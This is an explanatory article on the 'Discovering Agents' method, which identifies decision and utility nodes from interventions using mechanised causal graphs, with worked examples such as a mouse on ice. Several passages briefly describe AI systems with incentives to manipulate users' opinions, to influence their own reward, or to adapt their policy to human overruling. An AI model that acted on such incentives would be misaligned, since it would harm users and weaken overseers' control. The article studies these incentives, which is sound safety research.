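# Finding agents in causal graphs: decision and utility nodes, subagents and degrees of agency

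## Causal graphs, interventions and the idea of an agent that adapts

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow runs from one variable to another when changing the first, with all the others held fixed, can change the second. Researchers use these graphs to predict what would happen if someone changed part of a system. When the system includes people, firms or computer programs that make choices, researchers often label some variables as decisions, some as the goals those decisions serve, and the rest as ordinary facts about the surroundings. Usually the person who draws the diagram chooses these labels by judgement, because the arrows do not determine them. For example, in one graph a price influences sales, and sales influence profit. In another, the width of a rock influences the flow in a pipe, and the flow influences the level of a tank downstream. The two graphs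 have the same shape, but most people would say that only the first contains a choice.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to tell from the causes alone, by experiment, which nodes are choices and which are goals. Its six authors came from the AI company DeepMind, the University of Oxford and Imperial College London. They submitted the preprint on 17 August 2022 and a revision a week later, and DeepMind published their short summary, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, on 18 August. The journal version appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. In the abstract, which the AAAI conference on AI reprinted in 2024 as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, the authors claim that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Both parts of that qualification are important, but the preprint's abstract lacks it.

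### Structural causal models and interventions

In *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues explain the basic ideas with the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. Suppose the sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass is sure to be green the next day if the sprinkler was on, and has a 30% chance of being green if it was off. The grass is then green 51% of the time, and a neighbour who sees green grass can put the chance that the sprinkler was on at about 59%. If the neighbour instead paints the grass green, that chance stays at 30%. Turning the sprinkler on by hand raises the chance of green grass from 51% to 100%. So the sprinkler affects the grass and not the other way round. Nobody could learn this direction from the joint probabilities of sprinkler and grass, because they fit an arrow either way. The arrow adds information about what happens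 under an intervention, which is a change someone makes from outside the system.

A structural causal model (SCM), a tool that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, makes this precise. It has four parts:

- endogenous variables, which the model explains;
- exogenous variables, one for each endogenous variable, which stand for whatever the model leaves out;
- for each endogenous variable $V$, a function $V = f^V(\mathrm{Pa}^V, \mathcal{E}^V)$, where $\mathrm{Pa}^V$ are the parents of $V$ (the variables with arrows into it) and $\mathcal{E}^V$ is its exogenous variable;
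- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

All the randomness in the model comes from the exogenous variables. Once these have values, the functions determine all the other variables. The causal graph has an arrow from $W$ to $V$ whenever $f^V$ depends on the value of $W$.

The lawn example becomes a small SCM if we add rain, which falls on 30% of days. The sprinkler runs exactly when it is not raining, and the grass is green if it rained or the sprinkler ran. Arrows go from rain to sprinkler, from rain to grass, and from sprinkler to grass. With these functions, the grass is always green.

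A hard intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. Disconnecting the sprinkler, written $do(S = \text{off})$, removes the arrow from rain to sprinkler and leaves the other functions unchanged, so the grass is green only on the 30% of days when it rains. A soft intervention replaces the function with another that may still depend on the variable's parents. For example, if a sticking valve lets the sprinkler run on only half of the dry days, the grass is green on 65% of days. Hard interventions are the special case in which the new function is constant.

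An SCM keeps chance separate from the functions, so we can also use it to answer questions about what would have happened. For example, Mr Jones finds the sprinkler on and the grass green, and wonders whether the grass would have been green without the sprinkler. Since the sprinkler is on, he can infer that it did not rain. If the weather is kept dry and the sprinkler is set to off, the grass is not green.

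### Game graphs and decision rules

So far, Mr Jones's sprinkler follows a fixed function, so the model doesn't treat him as choosing. To represent a choice, modellers mark the sprinkler as a decision node (drawn as a square), the greenness of the grass as a utility node (a diamond) and the rain as a chance node (a circle). The arrow from rain to sprinkler becomes an information link, usually dashed, which means that Mr Jones can see whether it is raining before he decides. If he had to decide without looking outside, there would be no such link.

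Kenton and colleagues call the labelled diagram a game graph. A game graph with a single agent is also called a causal influence diagram. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used them instead to predict what a machine learning system would do if training made it good at its objective. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) extended the causal version to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities.

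The formal difference from an SCM is small. An SCM comes with a function for every variable, whereas a game leaves the decision variables without one and the agent fills the gap. For a decision $D$, the agent picks a decision rule $\pi^D$, a function from the information available at $D$ (plus an exogenous variable, in case the agent wants to randomise) to a choice. An agent's decision rules together make up its policy. Once every agent has a policy, the game is an ordinary SCM, and one can compute how well each agent does on average:

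$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{u} u \cdot \Pr{}^{\pi}(U = u)$$

Here $U$ is the sum of the agent's utility variables and $\Pr^{\pi}$ is the probability under the policies $\pi$.

Mr Jones gets a utility of 1 if the grass is green and 0 otherwise. He observes whether it is raining and chooses whether to water the lawn, so he has four deterministic decision rules. Watering in the rain makes no difference. The two rules that water the lawn on dry days therefore both have an expected utility of 1, and the two that don't both have an expected utility of 0.3, the chance of rain. With several agents, the best policy for one may depend on the policies of the others. The usual solution concept is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each agent's policy is a best response to the rest.

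### Interventions before and after the choice of a policy

When a causal graph includes a decision-maker, "intervene on the grass" can mean two things. Suppose a contractor replaces the lawn with a variety that needs no watering. If Mr Jones learns of this before he settles on a policy, he can leave the sprinkler off. Otherwise, he keeps watering needlessly. Hammond and colleagues call the first case a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention.

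The worked example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability. Attending university lowers a hard-working person's utility by 1 unit and a lazy person's by 2, and getting a job raises it by 5 for either. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. The only input to its automated hiring system is whether the applicant went to university.

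If somebody forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, the firm's hiring rule doesn't change. University reduces the worker's utility by 1.5 on average, so the worker's expected utility is 3.5 if the rule accepts graduates and −1.5 if it rejects them. Each of these rules is part of some Nash equilibrium of the original game. If instead a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows about it, a degree no longer carries any information about temperament. The firm's expected utility is then 0.5 from hiring an applicant and −0.5 from rejecting one, so it hires everybody, and the worker's expected utility is 4.25.

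One case sends everyone to university and the other sends half, so they differ in more than whether the change is announced. Announcing the first change gives a cleaner comparison. The firm would then hire every graduate, for the same reason as under the lottery, and the worker would get 3.5 whichever equilibrium had held before. The bad outcome of −1.5 can arise only because the firm set its hiring rule without knowing about the change. Hammond and colleagues stress that the difference depends on what agents know when they choose, not on the order of moves in the game.

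An agent can learn about a change from experience, as when a mouse that runs the same small maze many times learns that the floor has become more slippery. Kenton and colleagues say the mouse can adapt to a change that holds over all the trials, but will act on its old habits if the change affects only a single trial after learning has settled. They represent changes of the first kind as interventions on extra nodes, called mechanism variables, that describe how the ordinary variables depend on their parents.

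In all this work, either every agent knows about an intervention or none does. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) also allows interventions that only some agents know about.

### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton and colleagues' proposal relies on pre-policy interventions. Informally, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. For example, a firm that sets its product's price to maximise profit would probably charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. By contrast, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, and the water would run past it.

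The firm and the rock are hard to tell apart by their actual behavior alone, because both produce an output that is optimal for some outcome. The difference shows only when the link between output and outcome changes, so the definition needs interventions. The firm must also be aware of the change. If it keeps charging the old price because nobody has told it about its customers, that is no evidence that its prices are accidental. The rock would behave the same way however it was informed.

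In a companion essay, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, an overlapping group, explain the point through the direction of influence. Mr Jones turns on the sprinkler because it makes the grass green, and he probably would not bother if the grass did not need water. The consequences of an action therefore shape the policy that produces it. They do so through what Mr Jones knows about how grass responds to water, so nothing runs backwards in physical time.

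Older accounts of agency contain much of this already. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in his work of 1987 on the "intentional stance", held that to treat something as an agent is to find its behaviour usefully understood as an attempt to reach an objective. The cyberneticists Norbert Wiener and W. Ross Ashby described systems whose behaviour adapts so as to achieve one. Kenton and colleagues say that their definition may be an elaboration of these ideas or an alternative to them, depending on how one reads the originals. What it adds is an experiment. "Usefully understood" leaves room for argument about the rock, which an observer could describe, without any error of prediction, as wanting to stop the water. Widening the pipe leaves much less room. (Definitions that measure how far an objective compresses a description of behaviour have a similar difficulty with accidental optimality.)

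Decision theory and economics describe precisely what agents do, but they start from a list of who decides and what each decider wants. The causal definition needs neither, so it might be used to find the decision and utility labels. A 2020 proposal by Flint shows how hard it can be to find them. He defined an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target states. This covers many goal-seeking systems, but it does not determine which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment, and a game graph has to make that distinction.

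### What goes wrong when the graph is wrong

Labels matter in practice because researchers use them to draw conclusions about safety and fairness. Everitt and colleagues proved criteria for identifying incentives from a causal influence diagram. One of their examples is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In their graph, race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the student's education, and education influences the grade. If the high school is one of the model's inputs, the model's best predictions may depend on race, even though race is not an input. Removing the high school from the inputs removes that incentive. Researchers can work this out without training the model, but the conclusion depends on how accurate the graph is.

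Their second example is an algorithm that recommends posts. The posts influence the user's opinions, and both influence clicks. If clicks are the utility, the user's opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the system has an incentive to manipulate them, for instance by making the user more polarised and so easier to predict. To remove this incentive, Everitt and colleagues considered rewarding the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. In the new graph, no path leads from the influenced opinions to the utility, and the incentive seems to be gone.

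Kenton and colleagues, including Tom Everitt himself, found a gap in this argument. If engineers trained the click predictor on data from past users, a change in how people react to recommended posts would change the data, which would change the predictor and therefore the posts that the system learns to recommend. The policy would adapt to the way posts alter people's opinions. Under the new definition, that is a sign of goal-directed influence, although no arrow in the game graph shows it. Kenton and colleagues grant that the earlier paper was probably meant to describe another kind of predictor, for which its conclusion would hold. The theorems still hold, but the same graph fits both systems, and only one of them is safe in the intended sense. They advise trusting incentives read off a game graph only where the decision rules are the only rules in the system that change in response to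 others.

In a second case, the incentive criteria give a wrong answer because one agent in the graph isn't labelled as one. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems by reward, one component (the critic) estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) uses those estimates to pick an action. The action changes the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. Such a system learns to influence the reward. However, if the graph treats the critic as the only agent, with accurate estimates as its goal, and the actor as a mere conduit, as seems reasonable, the criteria imply that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, since neither lies on the path from the critic's estimate to the critic's goal. Kenton and colleagues credit the puzzle to a 2019 private communication from Christiano, who took it as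 a reason to doubt the whole method. They answer that the actor is also an agent by the test of adaptation, because it would choose differently if its action earned a different estimate from the critic. Labelling the actor as an agent blocks the false conclusion but doesn't show that the system has an incentive to influence the reward, because the 2021 criteria cover only single agents. An account of the influence that actor and critic exert jointly had still to be worked out.

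## How experiments label decision and utility nodes

To test whether a system adapts, an experimenter changes how the system's actions affect the world and checks whether it starts to act by a different rule. An ordinary causal graph can't show the result because it has nodes for actions and outcomes but none for rules. Kenton and colleagues solve this by adding every rule to the graph as a separate variable. Their main example, a mouse on an icy floor, is small enough to work out by hand.

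### The mouse on the ice

The mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go right ($D = 1$) or left ($D = 0$). Because of the ice, it reaches its chosen side with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slides to the opposite side. $X$ is the side where it ends up. The cheese is in the right square with probability $q = 0.9$ and in the left square otherwise. $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is $D \to X \to U$.

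A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can arrive on the right and find the cheese there, or it can slip to the left when the cheese happens to be on the left. Together these have probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

Choosing left gives the remaining 0.30. In general, the advantage of right over left is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, which here is 0.4. Right is therefore better when $p$ and $q$ are both above or both below one half, and left is better when one is above and the other below. If either is exactly one half, the choice makes no difference.

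Suppose someone moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, and leaves it that way long enough for the mouse to learn. Choosing right would get the cheese with probability 0.30, so the mouse switches to left, which brings the probability back to 0.70. It would also switch if the cheese stayed in its original place but the ice became so slippery that $p$ fell to 0.25. A smaller change may not change its choice. If $q$ drops only to 0.6, choosing right still gets the cheese with probability 0.55, so the mouse keeps choosing right. Anyone who tried only that change would wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't care where the cheese is.

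### Adding the rules to the graph

In the 2022 preprint, a mechanised SCM is a structural causal model whose endogenous variables are divided into object-level variables and mechanism variables. The object-level variables are the ordinary ones, such as $D$, $X$ and $U$. Each object-level variable $V$ has its own mechanism variable $\tilde V$, which specifies how $V$ depends on its object-level parents. In the mouse example, $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness $p$, $\tilde U$ is the cheese distribution $q$, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule. Since the mouse sees nothing before it moves, this rule is its probability of choosing right.

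The graph of such a model, the mechanised causal graph, has three kinds of arrow:

- object-level edges, such as $D \to X$;
- functional edges from each mechanism to its own variable, such as $\tilde X \to X$;
- mechanism edges between mechanisms, such as $\tilde U \to \tilde D$.

Only the mechanism edges are unusual. The statistician A. P. Dawid had already drawn graphs with a parameter node for each variable in 2002. He acknowledged that these nodes might be linked but did not explore the idea. Kenton and colleagues look for signs of agency in these links, because an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ means that the mouse's rule changes when the cheese distribution changes.

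The object-level graph must not contain cycles, but the mechanisms may influence each other in both directions. In the job market described earlier, the best hiring rule depends on which workers go to university, and the workers' best rule depends on whom the firm hires. When mechanisms form a cycle, the equations can have several solutions or none. Kenton and colleagues assume that there is exactly one solution under every intervention. The job market has several equilibria, so it meets this condition only if something else determines which one the players reach.

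An experimenter can also intervene on $X$, by putting the mouse in the right-hand square by hand in one trial, or on the mechanism $\tilde X$, by changing the ice in every trial. Measuring a mechanism takes many trials too. The decision rule $\tilde D$ is the pattern of the mouse's choices once its learning has settled, and determining it exactly would take infinitely many trials.

### How learning becomes an arrow between rules

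The arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ may look odd, because a mouse observes only whether it finds cheese in each trial, not the probability of finding it. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues use a bandit problem to show how such experiences turn into a direct arrow between mechanisms. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward that depends on the arm.

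In a two-round example, the arms are $X^1$ and $X^2$ and the rewards are $U^1$ and $U^2$. The program's policy in the second round, $\tilde X^2$, depends on the arm it picked and the reward it received in the first, so at this stage ordinary variables do influence a rule. The reward mechanism $\tilde U^1$ affects the reward $U^1$, which affects the policy $\tilde X^2$. The derivation then removes the first arm and the first reward from the graph while keeping their effects, so the path through $U^1$ becomes a direct arrow from $\tilde U^1$ to $\tilde X^2$. Finally, it merges the mechanisms of the two rounds. Observing a merged mechanism means observing it in the second round, while intervening on it means setting it in both. The resulting graph has one arm, one reward, their two mechanisms, and an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy.

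Ånestrand's master's thesis, *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (2024), starts from the same example and turns the step into a general method. He first models learning round by round, with each policy depending on the previous policy, the action taken and the reward received. From this he derives what he calls a temporally abstracted model, which describes the system after learning has converged rather than in any particular round. In this model, the arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy represents a dependence that built up over all of training.

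One commenter on Kenton and colleagues' online summary thought that some arrows pointed the wrong way. He saw the mechanisms as stored in the mouse's brain and learned by watching what happens, so he thought arrows should run from $X$ to $\tilde X$ and from $U$ to $\tilde U$. The bandit derivation answers this well for the mouse. $\tilde U$ is a fact about where somebody puts the cheese, and the detailed model includes the arrows from experience to policy before merging removes them. His objection is stronger for agents that can reflect. A person may change policy after a single event, and others may count on that. An ordinary variable then influences a rule within one round, which a mechanised graph does not allow. He also objected that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and it can be observed only through its object-level variable, it could be anything the modeller imagines. Kenton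 and colleagues in effect accept this, since they require a well-specified procedure for measuring and setting every mechanism. That is usually easy in a simulator but may not be for a person's tastes.

### Cutting a variable off from its effects

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, so both $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$ have arrows into $\tilde D$. But the mouse wants only the cheese, and its position matters to it only as a way of getting the cheese. The arrows alone do not show this difference between $X$ and $U$. Kenton and colleagues distinguish them with another kind of experiment, which removes a variable's effects and checks whether the mouse still responds.

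For this they define a structural mechanism intervention on a variable $V$. It is an intervention that sets the mechanism $\tilde V$ to some value $\tilde v$ under which $V$ ignores its object-level parents:

$$\Pr(V \mid \mathrm{Pa}^V, do(\tilde V = \tilde v)) = \Pr(V \mid do(\tilde V = \tilde v)).$$

Setting $q = 0.5$ is one such intervention, because it gives the mouse an even chance of the cheese wherever it ends up. Putting cheese in both squares is another. The experimenter cuts a variable off from its effects by applying such an intervention to each of the variable's children. She has to change the mechanisms, not just the values in one trial, because the agent must be able to learn that the link is gone.

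A mechanism edge $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

1. $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ under at least one way of cutting $W$ off from its children.
2. $\tilde V$ does not respond to $\tilde W$ under any way of cutting $V$ off from its children.

Cutting $W$ tests whether the agent values $W$ for its own sake. If it values $W$ only for what $W$ leads to, it will stop caring how $W$ comes about once $W$ leads to nothing. Cutting $V$ tests whether $V$ adapts for the sake of something downstream. An agent has no reason to revise a choice that has no effects, but a rule that depends on another rule through some fixed process will keep changing anyway.

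The following table shows the cuts applied to the mouse example. Each row gives the chance of getting the cheese before and after one mechanism changes.

| Link removed | Change tested | If it chooses right | If it chooses left | Mouse's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.70, then 0.30 | 0.30, then 0.70 | Switches |
| None | $p$ from 0.75 to 0.25 | 0.70, then 0.30 | 0.30, then 0.70 | Switches |
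| Position to cheese ($q = 0.5$) | $p$ from 0.75 to 0.25 | 0.50, then 0.50 | 0.50, then 0.50 | None |
| Choice to position ($p = 0.5$) | $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.50, then 0.50 | 0.50, then 0.50 | None |

The edge from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule is terminal because it meets both conditions. First, $U$ has no children, so there is nothing to cut on that side and the edge survives. Second, if the experimenter cuts the mouse's choice off from its position, the mouse stops responding to the cheese, however she makes the cut. For example, if the floor always carries the mouse to the right, moving the cheese lowers the chance of cheese from 0.9 to 0.1 for both choices, so the mouse has no reason to change its choice.

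The edge from the position's mechanism is different. Once the position has no bearing on the cheese, the mouse has the same chance of success wherever it goes, and it no longer matters how slippery the ice is. The edge does not survive cutting $X$ off from $U$, so it isn't terminal. (The entries of "None" assume that a mouse with two equally good options doesn't switch between them for no reason.)

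Cutting only the link from the mouse's choice to its position would have missed this difference. If the choice has no effect on the position, the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese or to the ice, so both edges disappear. The ice affects the same link that is being cut. The pseudocode does not address this overlap, but the natural reading is to compare only floors that ignore the mouse's choice, such as one that always carries it right and one that always carries it left. The mouse has no reason to prefer either move on either floor. A definition that relied on this cut alone would therefore label the position as a second goal. The experimenter has to remove the link from position to cheese to learn that the mouse goes to a square for the cheese and not for the square itself.

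Cutting $W$ alone would be no better, as the recommender system from the earlier discussion of incentives illustrates. Its click predictor learns from past users' data, so the graph has an arrow from the mechanism of users' opinions to the mechanism of predicted clicks. But the predicted clicks have no children in the graph, so they can't be adapting for the sake of anything downstream. Because they have no effects to remove, the cut on $V$ leaves the arrow in place. The arrow therefore fails the condition on $V$, and the predictor does not count as a decision-maker. The rough definition that DeepMind (2022) published for general readers mentions only the cut on $W$. It gives the right answer for the mouse, but a reader who relied on it could mistake the click predictor for an agent.

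### The procedure from data to labels

Kenton and colleagues put these tests together in two algorithms. The first takes the results of interventions on all the variables and produces a mechanised causal graph with its terminal edges marked. The second turns that graph into a game graph. Together they go through the following steps:

1. Take each ordered pair of variables $W$ and $V$, including the mechanisms. Hold all the other variables fixed by intervention and vary $W$. If the distribution of $V$ changes under any setting of the others, draw an arrow from $W$ to $V$.
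2. Check that the result is a mechanised graph. If an object-level variable influences a mechanism, or if some object-level variable doesn't have exactly one mechanism parent, stop and report an error.
3. For each arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$, hold the other mechanisms fixed, cut $W$ off from its children and vary $\tilde W$. If $\tilde V$ responds, mark the arrow as terminal.
4. For each arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$, cut $V$ off from its children and vary $\tilde W$ again. If $\tilde V$ responds, remove any mark.
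5. For every arrow that is still marked, label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. Label all remaining object-level variables as chance nodes.
6. Drop the mechanisms, keep the object-level arrows, and assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them.

The first step, leave-one-out causal discovery, finds the correct graph almost by definition, since an arrow means that one variable responds to another when the rest are held fixed. It works even when the graph has cycles, but the number of settings to try grows quickly with the number of variables.

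The mouse example has six variables and so thirty ordered pairs, seven of which give an arrow. The choice affects the position, and the position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Each of the three mechanisms affects its own variable, and the mechanisms of position and cheese both affect the mouse's rule. If the experimenter fixes the position and then varies the choice, the mouse's chance of getting the cheese stays the same, so there is no arrow from $D$ to $U$. If she fixes the mouse's rule and moves the cheese, the mouse's choices stay the same because the cheese affects them only through the rule, so there is no arrow from $\tilde U$ to $D$.

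The cuts then leave one terminal edge, from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. The mouse's choice becomes a decision, getting the cheese becomes a utility, and the position becomes a chance node. Most people would have given the same labels in advance. Kenton and colleagues worked this out on paper. They specified the game, deduced how a mouse that always plays optimally would respond, and checked that the algorithms recovered the original game. They also proved that the algorithms recover any game that meets five assumptions. The example shows that the procedure is consistent with its own definitions, but not how well it would work on a real animal that learns slowly and sometimes makes mistakes. In the journal version's abstract, Kenton and colleagues write of discovering "the presence of agents", which is slightly more modest than the preprint's "agents".

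### A chain with no agent

A test for agents should also find none in a system that has none. Kenton and colleagues include a chain of three variables, $X \to Y \to Z$, which has the same shape as the mouse's graph but involves no choices. Each variable has a mechanism, but no mechanism responds to any other, so the first algorithm draws no mechanism edges. Without mechanism edges there can be no terminal edges, so the output is an ordinary causal graph with no decision or utility nodes.

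The rock in the pipe is an example of such a chain, because the process that determined the rock's width does not respond to changes in the pipe or the tank.

It is instructive to put a clockwork toy in the mouse's place. Suppose the toy always heads right and slips on the ice just as the mouse does. While $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, nobody could tell the two apart by watching them. Both head right in every trial, and both end up at the cheese 70% of the time. After the cheese has moved and $q$ is 0.1, the toy still heads right and its success rate falls to 30%, while the mouse goes left and keeps its 70%. The toy's graph has arrows from its heading to its position and from its position to the cheese, but none between the mechanisms. (If its maker would have wound it differently for a different cheese distribution, the answer may change, because the rule for its heading would then include the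 maker's response.)

### Means and goals in learning systems

The distinction between goals and means becomes more useful when the right labels are less obvious. In the actor-critic system described earlier, where the actor follows the critic's estimates of reward, suppose action 1 leads to a reward of 10 and action 2 to a reward of 4, and the critic's estimates are accurate. If someone changes how actions affect the state of the world so that the two rewards swap, then after retraining the critic's estimates swap too, and the actor switches to action 2. The actor has responded to the change in the state's mechanism, but the procedure draws no arrow from that mechanism to the actor's rule, because the response came entirely through the critic. When leave-one-out discovery holds the critic's rule fixed at the old estimates, the actor keeps choosing action 1.

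An edge runs from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule because the critic's goal is accuracy, and the accuracy of an estimate depends on the reward that follows. This edge is not terminal, because the critic has no use for information about the state if the state no longer affects the reward. The critic's terminal edge comes from the mechanism of its accuracy score, $-(R - Y)^2$, where $R$ is the reward and $Y$ is the estimate for the action taken. The actor's terminal edge comes from the mechanism of $Y$. Neither component has the reward itself as a utility, although most engineers would name the reward first if asked what the system is for.

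A system that a human can overrule shows why it matters to distinguish rules from ordinary variables. In *How RL agents behave when their actions are modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt studied agents whose chosen action a human may replace before it takes effect. The chosen action corresponds to the mouse's choice, the executed action to its position, and the human's habit of overruling to the ice. An optimal agent generally takes that habit into account, so there is an edge from the mechanism of the executed action to the agent's decision rule. Langlois and Everitt drew the decision rule as an ordinary node with an information link from the modification into it, which could suggest that the agent sees whether the human has overruled it before it chooses. In the mechanised graph, the agent observes only the state, and the edge between mechanisms represents its adaptation to being overruled.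 The executed action gets no utility label because the agent cares about being overruled only insofar as this affects its utility, which is further downstream.

Some effects of an action are side effects, neither goals nor means. For example, smoking gives a smoker both pleasure and tar in the lungs, but the smoker smokes only for the pleasure. In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) approach such cases without mechanism variables. They pair what happened with what would have happened if the agent had not intervened.

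### From a game graph back to its mechanisms

Researchers often have a game graph already and want to know which experiments would confirm it. A third algorithm from Kenton and colleagues is meant for this case. It gives every variable a mechanism and uses a criterion that Koller and Milch published in 2003 to determine which mechanisms an agent's rule should respond to. To apply the criterion to a variable $V$ and a decision $D$, the modeller adds an imaginary extra parent to $V$. The algorithm draws an arrow from $\tilde V$ to $\tilde D$ if that parent could still carry information about the agent's utilities downstream of $D$ once $D$ and everything the agent observes before choosing are known. It marks the arrow as terminal if $V$ is one of the agent's utilities and some path from $D$ reaches $V$ without passing through another of them.

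If Mr Jones looks outside before deciding whether to turn on his sprinkler, he knows whether it is raining, and learning about an extra cause of rain would give him no more information about the grass. The algorithm therefore draws no arrow from the mechanism of rain to his rule. It does draw one if he has to decide without looking. In the original example this arrow would be hard to detect, because watering keeps the grass green whatever the weather, so he would water every day. Now suppose rain and the sprinkler together would flood the grass, so it stays green only if it gets water from exactly one source. With rain on 30% of days, watering without looking keeps the grass green 70% of the time and not watering keeps it green 30% of the time, so he would water. With rain on 70% of days, these figures would swap and he would leave the sprinkler off. An experimenter who varied the rainfall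 in the original example but never changed how the grass responds to water would miss the arrow, so leave-one-out discovery tries every setting of the other mechanisms.

Under the same five assumptions, converting a game graph into a mechanised graph and back gives the original game graph. Starting from a mechanised graph, converting to a game graph and back can lose information. This recovers the original only if every mechanism that responds to another also receives a terminal edge, that is, if only decision rules respond to other mechanisms. The click predictor breaks this condition because its dependence on users' reactions appears in the mechanised graph as a non-terminal edge. The conversion to a game graph drops that edge, and the third algorithm can't restore it.

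## The assumptions under which the labels are correct

To prove their procedure correct, Kenton and colleagues start with a system in which every decision, utility and agent already has its label. They hide the labels and apply the two algorithms to the results of every possible intervention. They prove that the output is the original game graph if the system meets five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group of their own.
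2. Whatever anyone does to the mechanisms, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation in which it might have to choose.
3. Each agent has a fixed order of preference among decision rules and uses it to break ties.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

Assumption 1 matters mostly for counting agents. The labels depend on only one consequence of it: every decision has a directed path to some utility of the same agent, and every utility has a directed path from some decision of the same agent, with no other utility of that agent along either path.

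### How the proof works

To show that the procedure finds every decision, Kenton and colleagues construct an experiment in which an optimal agent has to react to a change in the path from a decision $D$ to a utility $U$. The experimenter first makes each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that $U$ is 1 when $D$ is 1 and 0 when $D$ is 0, and stops all other variables from depending on $D$. The agent chooses $D = 1$. When the experimenter inverts the function for $U$, the agent switches to $D = 0$. In the mouse example, the experimenter clears away the ice ($p = 1$) and moves the cheese from always right ($q = 1$) to always left ($q = 0$). The mouse switches from going right to going left because going right no longer gets it the cheese.

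This response passes both tests for a terminal edge. It remains when the experimenter cuts $U$ off from its children, because the agent values $U$ itself. It disappears when she cuts $D$ off from its children, because every rule then has the same expected utility and the agent breaks the tie as it did before.

The proof must also rule out false labels. Suppose $W$ is not a utility, and the experimenter has cut it off from its children and fixed every mechanism except $\tilde W$ and one agent's rule. A change in $\tilde W$ can now affect only $W$ itself, which no agent values for its own sake, so the agent has no reason to respond. $W$ therefore never gets a utility label. No comparable argument rules out false decision labels, so Kenton and colleagues exclude them by assumption (Assumption 4).

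The procedure should also find a particular decision under weaker conditions, although it may label other variables as decisions too. The chosen variables must include the utility, or something on the path to it. The agent must care about that variable enough for the variable's mechanism to affect the agent's behaviour. Some available intervention must change the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to find out about the change. The agent must visibly react, but it doesn't have to behave optimally in every situation.

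### Optimal play and learning

Assumption 2 is the hardest for real agents to meet, because it excludes agents that learn slowly, settle for less than the best option or make mistakes. It guarantees the reaction that the proof depends on, and it lets the experimenter interpret arrows into a decision as information that the agent uses well.

The model has no dynamics. As soon as the experimenter changes a mechanism, every agent's rule takes its new equilibrium value, with no learning in between. This is still coherent, since the rule stands for behaviour after learning has settled, but the experimenter has to judge when that is. Suppose a mouse can tell after each trial which choice would have brought it the cheese, and always picks the choice with the better lifetime record. After 1,000 trials on the original ice, right leads by about 700 to 300. If $q$ then drops from 0.9 to 0.1, left gains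 on average 0.4 per trial and needs another 1,000 trials to catch up. An experimenter who stops after 500 sees no response, so the algorithm labels both the choice and the cheese as chance nodes, and she can't tell from the output that she stopped too soon. Waiting longer doesn't always help, because two agents that keep adapting to each other may never settle.

Mistakes do less harm than slowness because the procedure checks only whether a rule changes, not whether it is good. For example, a mouse might repeat its last choice if it found the cheese and switch if it didn't. On the original ice, this mouse goes right in 70% of trials and finds the cheese in 58%, compared with 70% for an optimal mouse. After $q$ drops to 0.1, it goes right in only 30% of trials, so its reaction is easy to see even though it is a poor optimiser. A mouse that hated cheese and always tried to avoid it would also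 react and get the same labels. A utility label therefore identifies what an agent responds to, but not whether the agent wants more or less of it.

Hammond and colleagues describe suboptimal agents by replacing optimal play with a "rationality relation", which specifies all the rules an agent might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. One such relation admits every rule whose expected utility is within some margin $\epsilon$ of the best. Suppose the mouse's margin is 0.4. When $q$ drops from 0.9 to 0.1, going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.30, compared with 0.70 under the best rule, so the mouse may keep going right and the experimenter may fail to detect that it is an agent.

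Such a mouse would find it harder to ignore the experiment in the proof, where there is no ice and the cheese is always on one side, so a wrong choice loses a full unit of utility. The mouse must go right at least 60% of the time before the cheese moves from right to left, and at most 40% of the time afterward. The theorem should therefore extend to agents with a modest margin, as long as they choose among acceptable rules in a fixed order, although Kenton and colleagues prove it only for optimal agents.

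### Choices in situations that never arise

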